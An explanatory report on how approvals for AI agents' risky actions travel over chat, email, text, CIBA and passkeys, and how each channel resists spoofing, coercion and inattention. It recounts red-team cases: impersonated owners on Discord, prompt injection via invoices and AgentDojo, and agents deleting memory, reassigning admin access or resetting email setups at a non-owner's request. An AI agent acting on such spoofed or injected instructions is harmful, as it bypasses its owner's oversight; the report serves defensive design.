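# Which communication channels should be allowed to authorize an AI agent's actions

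## Approvals and the channels that carry them

An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools to act, for example by sending an email, deleting a file, running a command or paying a bill. Many agents pause before a risky step until someone agrees to it, and this agreement is called an approval. The approver is usually a person but sometimes another AI model. A channel carries the request to the approver and the answer back, and may be a box on a screen, a text message or a phone call. The choice of channel matters because anyone who can fake or force the answer can make the agent act.

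A person using ordinary payment software enters the payment details in a form, whereas an agent fills them in itself. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains login standards, describes a user who uploads a scanned invoice with a spoken instruction. The agent must infer from these what the user wants and how far its own authority reaches. A spoken "sort this out" doesn't record a clear decision the way a button press does, so an approval step is a way to get one before the money moves.

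### From a task to a tool call

Suppose a company's finance manager tells an agent to pay the supplier bills due this week. One is a £48,000 invoice from a supplier whose bank details changed last week. The supplier may have switched banks, or a thief may have sent the notice of the change to divert the payment. The agent asks for approval to pay, and the manager has to answer.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Signals Directorate with five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a similar hypothetical case. A procurement agent has broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's access and approves payments without setting off an alert. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent performed every step.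 The agencies advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would presumably rule out the £48,000 payment. But payment agents with an approval step are already on the market, as *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) notes.

The model in such an agent requests a payment by writing a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies the details. A separate program, the runtime, receives the call and carries it out, so the model never accesses the bank account directly. *Tools* (2026), part of the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to outside systems, gives a sample call that contains little more than the name of a weather tool and the city to look up. A payment call would contain the payee, the account number, the amount and perhaps a reference.

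*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) defines a call broadly as any request from a model that makes an outside system read, write, compute or send something, so looking up a supplier's address counts as much as paying the supplier. The paper argues for checking permission at each call, since a broad credential granted at the start would let every later call through.

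The approval step comes between a tool call and its execution. In *SemaClaw* (2026), a design for personal agents, the runtime pauses at that point and sends the user the tool's name, the proposed arguments and a rationale. If the user approves, the call goes ahead, and if the user refuses, the runtime should discard it.

Most calls do not need a question, and somebody has to write the rule that picks out the ones that do. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a simple one:

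$$\text{ask} \iff p_{\text{success}} < \tau \;\lor\; \text{the action is irreversible} \;\lor\; \text{cost} > B$$

Here $p_{\text{success}}$ is the estimated chance that the action will succeed, $\tau$ is a confidence threshold and $B$ is the most the agent may spend on its own. Any one condition is enough to trigger the rule. With $B$ at £5,000, the invoice meets the cost condition, however confident the agent is. It probably meets the irreversibility condition too, since a transfer to a thief is hard to reverse.

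Other rules depend on where the agent acts and what it does. In *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), where agents run scientific workflows, reading and editing inside the user's project folders need no approval. Writing anywhere else in the home directory always requires approval, because it could change the agent's own permission settings. Submitting a workflow also always requires approval, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands.

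The system then has to act on the answer, and sometimes it doesn't. In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) replayed public workflows from the automation tool n8n, once with Approve and once with Reject. In 4 of 59 comparable workflows, the protected action ran after Reject. Three of these sent a customer reply, queued a video or published a post without checking the answer. The fourth followed its rejection branch, which wrote the status "Approved". The team also found the opposite fault in tests of CrewAI, a framework for building agents. The runtime recorded approvals but left 336 of 672 approved actions undone after a pause. Neither figure is a failure rate for deployed agents, because the team chose workflows whose approval paths it could interpret and ran many variations on the same 42 proposals in the CrewAI tests. Still, no channel can fix these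 faults, because they occur after the person has answered.

### Who is answering, what they may do and what they meant

Authentication establishes who someone is, authorization determines whether an action may go ahead, and confirmation establishes that the person intended that particular action. A single click is often used for all three, and it can succeed at one while failing at another.

Suppose the finance manager approves the invoice using a valid login. If company rules let her pay only up to £25,000 alone, the payment is still unauthorized, even though she is who she claims to be. If her limit were £100,000, the rules would allow the payment. But she may have thought she was approving a different invoice from the same supplier, or a payment to the old account, in which case she never confirmed this payment.

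A service needs to check the agent as well as the manager. South points out that it has to authenticate the agent software and the human user separately, and capture what the user intended to delegate. Authentication establishes only who they are, and the service must also decide whether this agent may do this thing for this person at this time. Surapani and colleagues similarly note that an agent can hold a valid token, a digital pass that software presents to other software, and still lack the authority for a specific request.

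Industry names blur the distinction between authentication and authorization. Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), a standard for getting a person's approval through their phone, is used with agents to obtain authorization.

*SemaClaw* distinguishes an agent's requests for permission from its other questions, but the difference can be small. *A2H* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents to contact people, includes an example in which an agent uses a card in Slack, a workplace chat tool, to ask an engineer named Bob which of two configuration files it should patch. Bob clicks the button for production, and the agent patches that file. The agent suspends itself to wait for permission only later, before it restarts the production servers. The protocol classes Bob's first click as a clarification, even though it led to an edit to a production file. In the invoice example, the equivalent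 question would be "Should I use the old account or the new one?", and an offhand answer would decide where £48,000 goes.

### How common approval steps are

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) catalogued 21 production agent systems as of April 2026, including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, Devin and Manus. Fifteen had runtime approval, in which the agent stops mid-task and a person accepts or rejects an operation. Sixteen let people set boundaries, such as the folders or networks the agent may reach, and 14 let people write rules for it. Several systems had all three. None of the 21 attached trust labels to data or automatically compared each action with the user's original request, two methods that researchers favour.

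Most of the 15 ask about one command or call at a time. The most common set of answers is allow, deny and some form of "always allow", which is a standing grant that covers later actions as well as the one on the screen.

The survey draws on official documentation, engineering blogs, system cards and incident reports, so it can miss mechanisms that companies have not disclosed. One researcher classified most of the material alone, and a second did spot checks. Coding tools make up much of the sample, and each system counts once regardless of how many users it has, so 15 of 21 does not estimate how many agent actions get an approval. Practice has also changed since April. Anthropic has made automated review the default on several plans, as it announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

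The survey has a larger gap: Wang and colleagues did not record which channel carries each approval, so their figures don't show how many approvals travel by chat, email or phone. They did record what the user approves, at what granularity, what triggers the prompt, which answers are possible, what limits fatigue and how much information appears. The Model Context Protocol also leaves the channel open. It recommends that a human be able to deny tool calls and that applications show the user a tool's inputs before making the call, but it doesn't prescribe how the user and the application interact.

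### The channels

An approval can travel by any of these:

- A prompt in the agent's own window. The program shows the proposed action and the user clicks or types yes. Claude Code's default was to ask this way before running commands or changing files, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.
- Workplace chat, such as Slack or Microsoft Teams. The request appears among colleagues' messages, and the approver replies or presses a button.
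- Email, with a reply or a link. An agent on a long task can send the message, pause, and resume when the answer comes.
- Text message. A sample in Twilio's *Introducing A2H* (2026), which describes a different protocol with the same name as the one in Bob's example, asks the user to approve a $450 flight and ends "Reply YES to approve."
- A phone or video call, in which a person or an automated voice puts the request and hears the answer.
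- A push notification, an alert from an app on the approver's phone. Auth0's *Asynchronous Authorization* gives the wording "Approve payment of $50.00 to ExampleCorp".
- A passkey on a phone. This is a secret key, held on the device, that signs a challenge from one particular service. The owner typically unlocks it with a fingerprint, a face scan or a PIN.
- A device with its own screen, such as a bank's card reader that displays the payee and the amount and produces a code when the customer presses a button.
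- A second person, who must agree as well and who may answer by any route.
- Another AI, an automated approver that decides in a person's place whether the action may run.

Strictly speaking, a second person and an automated approver give approvals rather than carry them. This section covers them because designers choose them at the same time as the channels, and because adding either one changes what an attacker has to do.

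A single approval can also use several routes. Twilio's sample request goes out by text message, but its settings require a passkey as proof of the user's approval. CIBA works similarly. The agent's software sends a request to the identity provider, the service that manages the user's login, and receives a reference number. The provider then notifies a device that the user registered beforehand, by push, text or email. The agent's software can repeatedly check with the provider for an answer, or the provider can notify it. If the user approves, the provider issues the agent a token. *AI Identity* (2026) describes such an approval as out-of-band, meaning that it travels by a different route from the one where the request arose.

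### Spoofing, coercion and inattention

Spoofing means making an approval appear to come from someone who did not give it. Kodathala and colleagues recount a case from *Agents of Chaos*, a two-week study in which researchers attacked working agents. An outsider changed their display name on Discord, a chat service, to the name of an agent's owner and opened a private channel. The agent inferred from the name and tone that this was the owner, deleted its memory and configuration files, and reassigned administrative access. In the invoice example, an attacker would do the same by sending "yes, pay it" from an account displaying the finance manager's name.

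Coercion means using threats or pressure to make a real approver say yes. For example, a director tells the manager that she will lose her job unless the £48,000 goes out by five o'clock, and she approves a payment she would otherwise have held back.

An approval can fail even with no attacker in the conversation, because a real approver may say yes without checking the request. The manager, for example, approves nine payments before lunch and never compares the account number on the £48,000 one with the number on earlier invoices. Anthropic's engineers call it approval fatigue when people stop looking closely after many prompts. Attackers can exploit this habit. Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires more than a password to log in, and in an MFA fatigue attack, the attacker sends a person repeated login prompts until the person accepts one.

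A channel may be strong against one of these and weak against another because each attacks a different part of the exchange. With a passkey, for example, someone who copies the manager's display name cannot produce a signature from the key on her phone. But the phone makes an equally valid signature whether she has read the account number, tapped the button in a hurry, or been coerced. Kodathala and colleagues add that a passkey signs its challenge without displaying it, so what she sees depends on the page that asks for the signature.

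A phone call has different weak points. The manager will find it harder to approve without looking if a colleague reads out the new account number and waits for her to compare it with an old invoice. But if the voice on the line is the only evidence of who is speaking, an impostor who can imitate the manager's voice can give the approval. A live conversation also lets a bully pressure the manager. Adding a second approver means a bully has to frighten two people, but it may do little about inattention if each assumes the other has checked.

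The invoice payment can also go to a thief when the manager herself approves it, carefully and under no pressure. If a thief's letter fooled whoever updated the supplier's record, the agent's request will match that record, and checking every digit against it won't reveal the fraud. To catch it, someone has to confirm the new details with the supplier, for instance by ringing a number the company held before the change.

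## Channels that the agent or a thief can also use

Calling the supplier on a number the company already had is a useful check because the thief who sent the letter does not control that number. The finance manager's approval likewise needs to come through a channel that an attacker who has taken over the agent cannot use. Otherwise, the attacker could fake her approval, and requiring it would give no protection.

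Kodathala and colleagues turn this idea, which they call independence, into a definition. They begin with everything the agent can touch: the text it is working from, its tools and whatever they return, its chat with the user, the computer it runs on, and any password or key on that computer. They then suppose that an attacker controls all of it. An approval is a separate check on the agent only if this attacker cannot do any of the following:

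- read it, by seeing a valid answer or reconstructing one
- forge it, by computing a valid answer without the approver
- answer it, by replying over the route that carries the answer

If any of these is possible, an attacker who breaks into the agent can get its actions approved. The full definition also rules out altering what the approver sees, applying an approval to a different action, and using the same approval twice. Formally, the probability that an action runs without the person having approved it must be negligible.

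Login systems usually count kinds of evidence instead, such as something the user knows (a password), has (a phone), or is (a fingerprint). A password and a one-time code count as two kinds. But if the user types both into the same fake login page, the thief gets both at once, and the code adds no protection against that thief. The strength of the evidence depends on where it is kept and who can get at it.

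### Four ways to say yes

Suppose the agent runs on the finance manager's laptop and an attacker controls both. The agent asks her to approve the £48,000 payment.

If she approves an action by typing "yes" in the agent's chat, her approval meets none of the requirements, because the word isn't secret and the attacker can type it in the same window.

She could authorize the payment with a one-time code. An authenticator app computes these codes from the current time and a secret that it shares with the service. If she keeps that secret in a password manager on the laptop, the agent can compute the code too. Moving the app to her phone prevents this, but if she types the code into the agent's chat, the agent can read it and could use it for a different payment, because the code isn't tied to the one she had in mind.

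The person asked to approve an action could reply by email. But if the agent manages her mail, it can read the request and answer from her real address, and a check for forged senders would find nothing wrong. Removing the agent's permission to send mail would block that reply, but if the message contained an approval link, an agent that can read the message and open web pages could still follow it. Email to the finance director, whose mailbox the agent cannot open, would be independent of this agent. Whether a channel is acceptable therefore depends on what each agent can access.

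Or she could use a passkey on her phone. The secret key is on a device the attacker does not control, so the attacker cannot read it, forge its signature or answer in its place. Kodathala and colleagues reject a passkey on the laptop itself, even though an ordinary login system would count it as "something she has".

The manager's phone qualifies only if nobody else can register a phone in her name. In the team's reference design, a person needs a one-time token, delivered by a separate route, to register a first passkey. When the researchers dropped this condition from their formal model, the proof that only the manager could approve no longer held. A company would have the same problem if it sent approval requests to the number in its staff directory and let the agent edit the directory.

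All of these verdicts assume that the attacker controls the whole laptop, but often the attacker will control less. For example, a model may have followed instructions hidden in an invoice while the runtime around it still works properly. An Approve button in the agent's window then requires a real click, which the model cannot supply unless it has a tool that controls the mouse. A company therefore has to decide how much of the machine to trust before it can tell whether a channel is independent.

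### What login rules require of a second channel

The problem of separate channels arose in login services long before it arose with agents. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets rules for how US federal agencies' online services check who is logging in. It does not cover an agent's payments, but approvals are sent over many of the same channels.

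The guidelines describe an out-of-band authenticator as a physical device that the user controls and that the service can reach over a separate channel from the one used to log in. Both channels may end on the same device, as long as it does not leak information from one to the other without the user's participation. A laptop seems to fail this condition if an agent running on it can read both the browser and incoming messages.

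NIST bans email for out-of-band authentication for three reasons. A password alone may be enough to open the mailbox, someone may intercept the message in transit or at a mail server, and an attacker may reroute it by tampering with the internet's address system. A fourth reason, which NIST does not list, is that an agent with access to its owner's mail can read the message too. NIST still allows services to email a code to confirm an address or recover an account.

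Text messages and phone calls are still acceptable under certain conditions. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, a chapter of the same guidelines, classes the public telephone network as "restricted", the only method in that class at publication. An organization that uses it must assess and accept the risk, warn users, offer them at least one unrestricted alternative, and plan for when the method is no longer acceptable. Before sending a code, the service should also check for warning signs such as a new SIM card or a number recently moved to another carrier. Changing the registered number counts as registering a new authenticator and requires the same checks.

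An earlier edition of NIST's rules prohibited internet phone numbers for this purpose, but NIST's *Change Log* records that the current edition lifts the ban. The ban may still make sense for an agent's approvals, because a SIM card sits in one phone, whereas an internet number can ring in an app on the laptop where the agent is working. A channel that complies with NIST's rules can therefore still be within the agent's reach.

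The guidelines also require the user to copy a code from the login page to the phone, or from the phone to the login page. The code must have at least six random digits, work only once and expire within 10 minutes. Some services used to show the same code in both places and ask the user to tap Approve if the two matched. NIST no longer accepts this, because people may tap without comparing, especially after many requests. It also doesn't accept having the user choose from a short list of numbers, because the user may guess. A service that sends push notifications should limit how many it sends.

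NIST accepts a code transferred in either direction, but the approval is independent of the agent only when the manager types the code into her phone. The agent can see the code displayed in its window, but it has no phone from which to submit it. If the code instead arrives on her phone and she types it into the agent's window, the agent sees a valid answer.

### How CIBA reaches the second device

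CIBA, the standard that sends an agent's request through an identity provider, keeps the answer away from the agent in a similar way. Fernandez, Walter and colleagues (2021), in *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow*, set out the exchange. For the invoice, it would go like this:

1. The agent's software proves its own identity to the provider. It states what access it wants and identifies the manager with exactly one hint, such as her phone number. It may add a short message for her to see.
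2. The provider checks the request and returns a reference number that is too long to guess, along with an expiry time. In the specification's example, the request lasts 120 seconds.
3. The provider chooses how to contact the manager, typically by opening a session on her phone. It checks who she is and then asks for her decision.
4. The agent's software collects the result. If it has to keep asking, it may do so by default at most once every five seconds. In "push" mode the provider delivers the tokens directly.
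5. Once the software has exchanged the reference number for tokens, the number stops working.

The manager's answer goes from her phone to the provider, so the agent's software learns the outcome without handling the answer. But this protection depends on the third step, because the standard lets the provider choose the channel. If the provider emails the manager, the question is back in a mailbox that the agent may read.

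The short message, called a binding message, appears on both devices so that the user can see that the prompt on her phone belongs to the request she started. ConnectID (2026), an Australian digital identity service, makes it mandatory and requires a readable statement of purpose. But the requesting software supplies the text, so a hijacked agent could misdescribe the payment. And if the manager only compares the messages and taps to approve, the provider is relying on the kind of comparison that NIST no longer accepts for logins. Requiring a passkey at that point would avoid that problem.

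CIBA also has an optional defence against unwanted prompts. The user chooses a secret code, and software must supply it before the provider will contact her phone. This stops a stranger who knows only her number from starting a request. The software must ask for the code each time and must not store it. But if the requesting software is the agent, she types the code into a window that the agent controls, and a hijacked agent could keep it, so the code protects her much less against the agent than against outsiders.

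The result is a bearer token, which works for whoever holds it. Kodathala and colleagues note that the token is not the manager's signature on the payment. It would therefore be weak evidence if the supplier or an auditor later asked what she had agreed to.

### How a passkey resists a fake page

A thief who has no access to the agent can instead send the manager to a page that imitates the approval service. If she types a one-time code there, the thief can enter it on the real service before it expires. Having the code on a second device does not prevent this, because nothing ties the code to the session she meant to approve. NIST therefore does not class one-time codes or other out-of-band methods as phishing-resistant. It reserves that term for methods that prevent an impostor from obtaining a usable response without relying on the user to notice the fraud.

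Passkeys qualify. W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), the standard behind them, comes from the main standards body for the web. When the manager registers, her phone creates a pair of mathematically linked keys. It keeps the private key and gives the public one to the service. Each later use goes through these steps:

1. The service generates a random challenge, a number it has not used before. The standard's sample code uses 32 random bytes.
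2. Her browser passes the challenge on, together with the address of the page that asked for the signature.
3. Her phone alerts her and shows which accounts she can use and which site is asking.
4. She confirms with a fingerprint or another unlocking gesture.
5. The phone signs the challenge and the address with the private key and returns the signature.
6. The service looks up her public key and uses it to check the signature.

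In symbols, the signature is

$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_{sk}\big(a \,\|\, H(c, o)\big)$$

where $sk$ is the private key, $a$ is data from the phone about this use of the key, $c$ is the challenge and $o$ is the address of the page. $H$ is a hash, a function that condenses data into a short fingerprint, and $\|$ means that one piece of data follows the other.

The fake page fails because the passkey belongs to the real service's address, and the browser and the phone will not use it for any other. The thief can't reuse an old signature either, because the next challenge will be different. A service can also derive the challenge from the details of a payment, which ties the signature to that payment.

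Berladskyy and Aßmuth built attacks on passkeys to test this claim (*An Analysis of Attack Vectors Against FIDO2 Authentication*, 2026). They concluded that passkeys are largely phishing-resistant and that a successful attack takes substantial effort and resources.

However, many consumer passkeys sync through a cloud service, which copies the key from the phone to the owner's other devices. If one of those is the laptop where the agent runs, the key is on that laptop too, although using it still requires a fingerprint or PIN. NIST treats synced keys as exportable and does not accept them at its highest assurance level, which requires the key to stay inside protected hardware.

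That level also requires the user to do something explicit for each request, such as pressing a button, so that malicious software on the computer cannot use the key without the user's knowledge. If a USB security key is plugged into the agent's laptop, the agent can request a signature but cannot press the button. The manager can press it, but if the key has no screen, she has to trust the laptop to show her correctly what she is signing.

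### How codes, prompts and keys compare

Google (2019) measured how well different login checks stop account thieves, in a year-long study with New York University and the University of California, San Diego. The study covered 350,000 hijacking attempts on 1.2 million users and 14 kinds of login challenge, according to Thubron, in *Google study shows the importance of recovery phone numbers*. The Next Web (2019) reported the share of attacks that three of the challenges blocked:

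| Login check | Automated attacks | Bulk phishing | Targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Prompt on the user's device | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Physical security key | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The differences are largest for targeted attacks, such as those by hired hackers, which are probably the closest match to an attempt to steal a £48,000 payment. Text codes let through 24% of these attacks and prompts let through 10%. The Next Web suggests that prompts did better because getting someone to tap one is harder than tricking them into giving away a code.

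The study is seven years old, and attackers have had time to adapt, especially by flooding people with prompts. It also measured outsiders trying to log in, so its percentages do not apply to a hijacked agent. Text codes stopped 96% of bulk phishing in the study, but they would not stop an agent that controls a laptop where the texts also appear.

A more recent figure is more encouraging but less useful for comparing channels. Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025) reports that multi-factor authentication can block over 99% of identity-based attacks, but it doesn't separate codes, prompts and keys. More than 97% of those attacks try to guess passwords, according to Help Net Security's *What Microsoft’s 2025 report reveals about the new rules of engagement*, and almost any second check defeats a guessed password. A method that stopped all the guessing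 could let through a third of the other attacks and still block about 99% overall.

### Does a second device help?

The one experiment here that tests a second device with agents found no measurable benefit from it. Kodathala and colleagues compared two ways of asking for approval. Both used a trusted display, whose text comes from the action itself and not from the agent's description. One appeared on the agent's computer and needed only a confirmation, while the other appeared on a phone and needed a passkey signature.

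The researchers ran 28 scripted attack scenarios against several kinds of simulated approver, and the two versions performed identically in 137 of the 140 comparisons. The other three differed because only the phone version offered an "allow similar" option, so the device was not the cause. The versions also matched in every comparison on 609 pairs of an ordinary task and an attack from AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in the data an agent reads.

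Kodathala and colleagues reply that no experiment compromised the display on the agent's computer, so a confirmation there was bound to work as well as one on a phone. They base their case for the phone on their threat model and formal proofs. Malicious code that takes over the agent's computer can reach the question and the answer if they are on that computer, but not if they are on the phone. The passkey signature also lets an outsider verify the approval later. They consider the second device worth using when the agent's computer may be compromised or when somebody will need proof of the approval.

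The reply is fair, but the phone's main benefit remains untested. The experiment does show that moving an accurate display to another device adds little if the only problem is a misled agent.

The approvers were programs that compared the display with the task, and the phone was also simulated in software. No people took part. The researchers assumed how often each program would miss something. One overlooked a change to the name part of an email address 20% of the time. A real manager might read a payment more carefully on her phone because it interrupts her, or less carefully because the screen is small and she is on a train. The researchers leave that question to a future user study.

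A second device also works only if the user has it at hand. TechRadar's *Google proves that recovery numbers are crucial for account security* reports that in one of Google's experiments, 38% of users did not have access to their phone when asked to verify their identity. A manager without her phone cannot approve an urgent payment, and any fallback by email would give a hijacked agent another way to authorize it.

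For the £48,000 invoice, the value of approving by phone depends largely on where the agent runs. If it runs on a remote server and the manager approves on a laptop it cannot access, the laptop is already a second device, and a phone would mainly add a signature. If the agent runs commands on her laptop, it may be able to control both the screen and the button, and the phone may be her only device that it cannot control.

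## Proving who sent an approval by chat, email or phone

A manager who has only her phone may well answer the agent's question in Slack or Microsoft Teams, with a word or a tap. The software that receives the reply then has to determine whether it came from her.

Companies ran their systems from chat rooms, a practice called chat-ops, for years before they had AI agents. Sigler (2014), in *What Is ChatOps?*, credits the term to GitHub, the code-hosting company, and describes team members typing commands that a bot carries out through scripts, from releasing new code to responding to a security incident. Slides by Newland (2013), then at GitHub, show an engineer using the company's bot, Hubot, to try a change on one server, check a graph of that server's performance, and then apply the change more widely.

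Haacked's *Introducing Abbot* (2021), a blog post by a developer who had used Hubot at GitHub, gives two reasons for running commands through a bot in a shared chat room: automating routine tasks reduces errors, and colleagues who see the commands can help or learn from them. GitHub's *Using ChatOps to help Actions on-call engineers* (2021) describes an engineer named Mona who diagnoses a fault in a fraction of the usual time. She doesn't need access to the database because Hubot has it, but anyone who can pass for Mona in the chat room can use Hubot's access too.

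Agent makers adopted chat for much the same reasons. Relevance AI's *Slack tool approvals* promotes one-click approval inside Slack, where people can see which tool the agent would use, and with what settings, without switching programs. Thread, which makes service-desk software, suggests Slack approvals for administrative changes and out-of-contract spending at companies "where the approver will actually answer in Slack". Thread says that if Slack isn't connected, the agent should use Thread's own approval request or stop.

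### Four grades of evidence

When the manager's "yes" arrives, the receiving software may have any of four kinds of evidence about who sent it:

| Evidence | What it shows | Who else could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Display name | The name on the sender's profile | Anyone who can message the agent |
| Account identifier | The account that sent the message, according to the platform | Anyone, or any app, able to post from that account |
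| Logged-in session | That the sender's device has a current login | Someone at her unlocked laptop, or an agent running on it |
| Signature | That a particular key signed this approval | Someone who can unlock and use the key |

An account identifier is a string of letters and digits that stays the same when the user changes their name. It isn't secret, so someone else could type a manager's identifier into a chat. It is evidence of who sent a message only when the platform attaches it.

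A service that can inspect the session can check more, such as how recently the person logged in and from where, but an agent's maker often can't. Anthropic's *Restrict access*, part of the documentation for its Slack agent, explains that messages arrive from Slack's servers rather than the sender's network, so a company's list of permitted network addresses doesn't cover them. Anthropic also doesn't enforce the company's Slack session-length policy for these messages.

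Ordinary chat messages carry no signature from their sender. Slack attaches a code to the events it sends to an app, computed from the event and a secret shared with the app's developer, but this shows only that Slack sent the event. Aikido's *@slack/bolt is vulnerable to Improper Authentication* reports that versions of Bolt, a framework for building Slack apps, before 4.7.3 would run with an empty secret. An attacker could then compute valid codes for made-up events, presumably including a "yes" from the manager's account. The flaw affected only apps whose developers had left the secret blank or relied on the default settings.

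### Agents that judge identity for themselves

In the Discord impersonation described earlier, an agent obeyed an outsider who had taken its owner's name, but only on the outsider's second attempt. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports the case. Its six agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, and used the models Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had their own virtual machines and email accounts, and talked to people mainly through Discord. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to break them.

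The outsider first changed their display name in a channel where the agent, Ash, had already refused several of their requests. Ash noticed that the Discord user ID had stayed the same and refused again. The second attempt, in a private channel, worked because Ash had no record there of the earlier refusals. The ID was still the outsider's, but nothing required Ash to compare it with the owner's. In a later test, a researcher used the same method to make Ash email a fabricated accusation to all its contacts.

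Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's user ID in the agent's standing instructions. They add that this gets harder when an agent works across several platforms, some of which may have no stable ID to check.

An ID also doesn't help if someone has stolen the account. One researcher emailed two other agents, Doug and Mira, pretending to be their owner and warning that an impostor had taken over the owner's email and Discord accounts. Both agents rightly refused to believe it, but they confirmed their view by messaging the Discord account to ask whether it still belonged to the owner. They took the reply, "I am still me, your creator", as proof, although a thief would have sent the same answer. Each agent also treated the other's agreement as support, even though both relied on the same account. They dismissed every other form of proof the researcher offered, so an owner who really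 had lost the accounts would have had no way to warn them.

Ash made a different mistake with a researcher who was not its owner and was open about who she was. She wanted it to delete an email containing a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails and eventually offered to reset its whole email setup. It double-checked with her before doing so, but not with the owner. The reset deleted the setup and cut Ash off from its mail, but the email with the secret remained in the mailbox.

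Shapira and colleagues looked for failures and did not estimate how often they happen. Several researchers tried to impersonate the owner before one succeeded, and the team did not document every failed attempt. The agents had few restrictions and an unfinished setup, so a commercial product might do better.

In all three cases, the language model determined whether to trust the sender. A separate program that compares account IDs before a message reaches the model is harder to fool, because a new channel or a confident tone doesn't affect the comparison.

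### How agent products check the sender

Anthropic's *Channels reference* describes a program of this kind for Claude Code, its coding agent. The feature is still a preview. The program runs on the user's computer and connects Claude Code to a messaging app such as Telegram, Discord or iMessage. When the agent needs permission to run a command, the approval goes through these steps:

1. Claude Code opens the usual question in its own window and gives the request an ID of five random letters.
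2. The connecting program sends the question and the ID to the user's chat app.
3. The user replies yes or no, followed by the ID.
4. The program checks who sent the reply and passes on the answer. Claude Code applies it only if the ID matches an open request.

The question stays open in both places, and the first answer counts. The ID shows which question an answer belongs to, but not who sent it, because everyone who can see the question can see the ID. To identify the sender, the program relies on a list of approved accounts. Anthropic says its approved plugins silently drop messages from any account the user has not added.

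Developers who write their own connecting program have to check the sender's ID, not the chat room's, or anyone in an approved group could give the agent instructions. Anthropic also warns them not to relay approvals through a channel that doesn't authenticate senders. These checks keep outsiders from instructing the agent, but the connecting program runs on the same computer as the agent, so an attacker who controls that computer could control the program too.

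OpenClaw's rules depend on the platform. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, only accounts on an approver list can answer approval requests on Discord or Telegram. In Slack, Teams and Matrix, anyone allowed to use the agent in a chat can by default answer requests that begin there. A company can also turn on a setting that sends requests to named Slack approvers. OpenClaw's documentation advises treating the power to answer approvals as equivalent to the power to run commands on the machine, so an owner who gives dozens of people access to the agent through a channel may unintentionally be giving them that power too.

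The code that enforces such rules can also fail. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-23521* (2026) describes a flaw in how OpenClaw handled Slack commands, with a severity of 9.8 out of 10. If the owner had allowed direct messages from anyone, any Slack user who could message the agent could also run privileged commands, regardless of the access lists. OpenClaw fixed this in version 2026.2.14.

According to Anthropic's *How it works*, anyone in a Slack channel can give its agent, Claude Tag, a task, and anyone can redirect a colleague's task by replying in the thread. In channels, the agent uses its own accounts on the customer's other systems. Tenable, a security firm, points out that everyone in the channel therefore shares one credential. If the agent has access to the finance system, a colleague without access could ask the agent to use it for them.

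By default, Claude Tag does not answer in a channel that includes guests. If a company changes that setting, guests may talk to it, but Anthropic states that a guest who clicks approve does not grant permission. Enterprise customers can limit who uses it by role, but these limits do not cover posts by other apps and bots that mention the agent. No setting restricts a single channel to a list of named people.

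NVIDIA separates conversation from some approvals in NemoClaw, which runs an OpenClaw agent in a restricted environment. The operator can chat with the agent through Telegram, but approves new network connections to unlisted sites in a separate terminal program. Someone who took over the operator's Telegram account could give the agent work, but could not use that account to approve these connections.

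### Other apps and outsiders in Slack and Teams

A correct account ID doesn't prove who or what was using the account, which in workplace chat may be another app. In *Experimental Security Analysis of the App Model in Business Collaboration Platforms*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) studied what a malicious app could do in Slack and Teams. Neither company publishes its code, so they built test apps and observed how these interacted with users and other apps. The researchers ran the tests only in private workspaces where they were the sole members.

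An app can post messages as a user who has authorized it to do so. Researchers built test apps that used this ability to give commands to other apps, sending emails in a victim's name and merging code changes without the user's approval. The test apps also intercepted commands meant for other apps, launched fake video calls and read private messages without permission.

The team used the permissions and features that apps declared to estimate that 1,493 of 2,460 Slack apps (61%) were potentially vulnerable to commands that another app sent in a user's name. 563 of the Slack apps (23%) requested the permissions needed to send such commands. On Teams, 427 of 1,304 apps (33%) were potentially vulnerable. The team did not look for real attacks.

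Slack and Microsoft confirmed that the attacks worked but did not class them as security vulnerabilities. They regarded the workspace as a trusted environment and expected administrators to manage which apps people installed, although at the time both products let any user install any app by default. *Hazard Integrated* (Zha, Wang and colleagues, 2022), another study of team chat systems, found that some of the vendors' security assumptions contradicted one another. Chen and colleagues suggested asking the user to confirm every interaction between apps, but called that "user-hostile". It would also give people many more requests to approve.

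The research is four years old, and the companies may have tightened their rules since. If the same permissions still apply, an app that the finance manager once authorized to post for her could post "approve" from her account, and the message would pass a check of the account ID. A button might be safer, because permission to post messages as a user may not include permission to press buttons as that user.

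It can still be hard to find out what an app is able to do. In *Lost in Permissions*, Longo, Verna and colleagues (2026) collected data on more than 8,000 apps for Microsoft 365, the suite that includes Teams, and found that only 1,069 showed both a description and a list of permissions.

Other flaws let people deceive their colleagues directly. Charikov and Vanunu (2025), in *Exploiting Microsoft Teams*, a report for the security firm Check Point, describe four that a guest or a malicious employee could have used:

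- editing a sent message without the usual "Edited" label
- making a notification appear to come from someone else, such as the chief executive
- renaming a private chat so that the other person appeared to be someone else
- choosing the name that appeared on an incoming call

Check Point reported the flaws to Microsoft in March 2024. Microsoft fixed the unmarked edits that May and two more flaws by September, but did not fix the forged caller names until October 2025.

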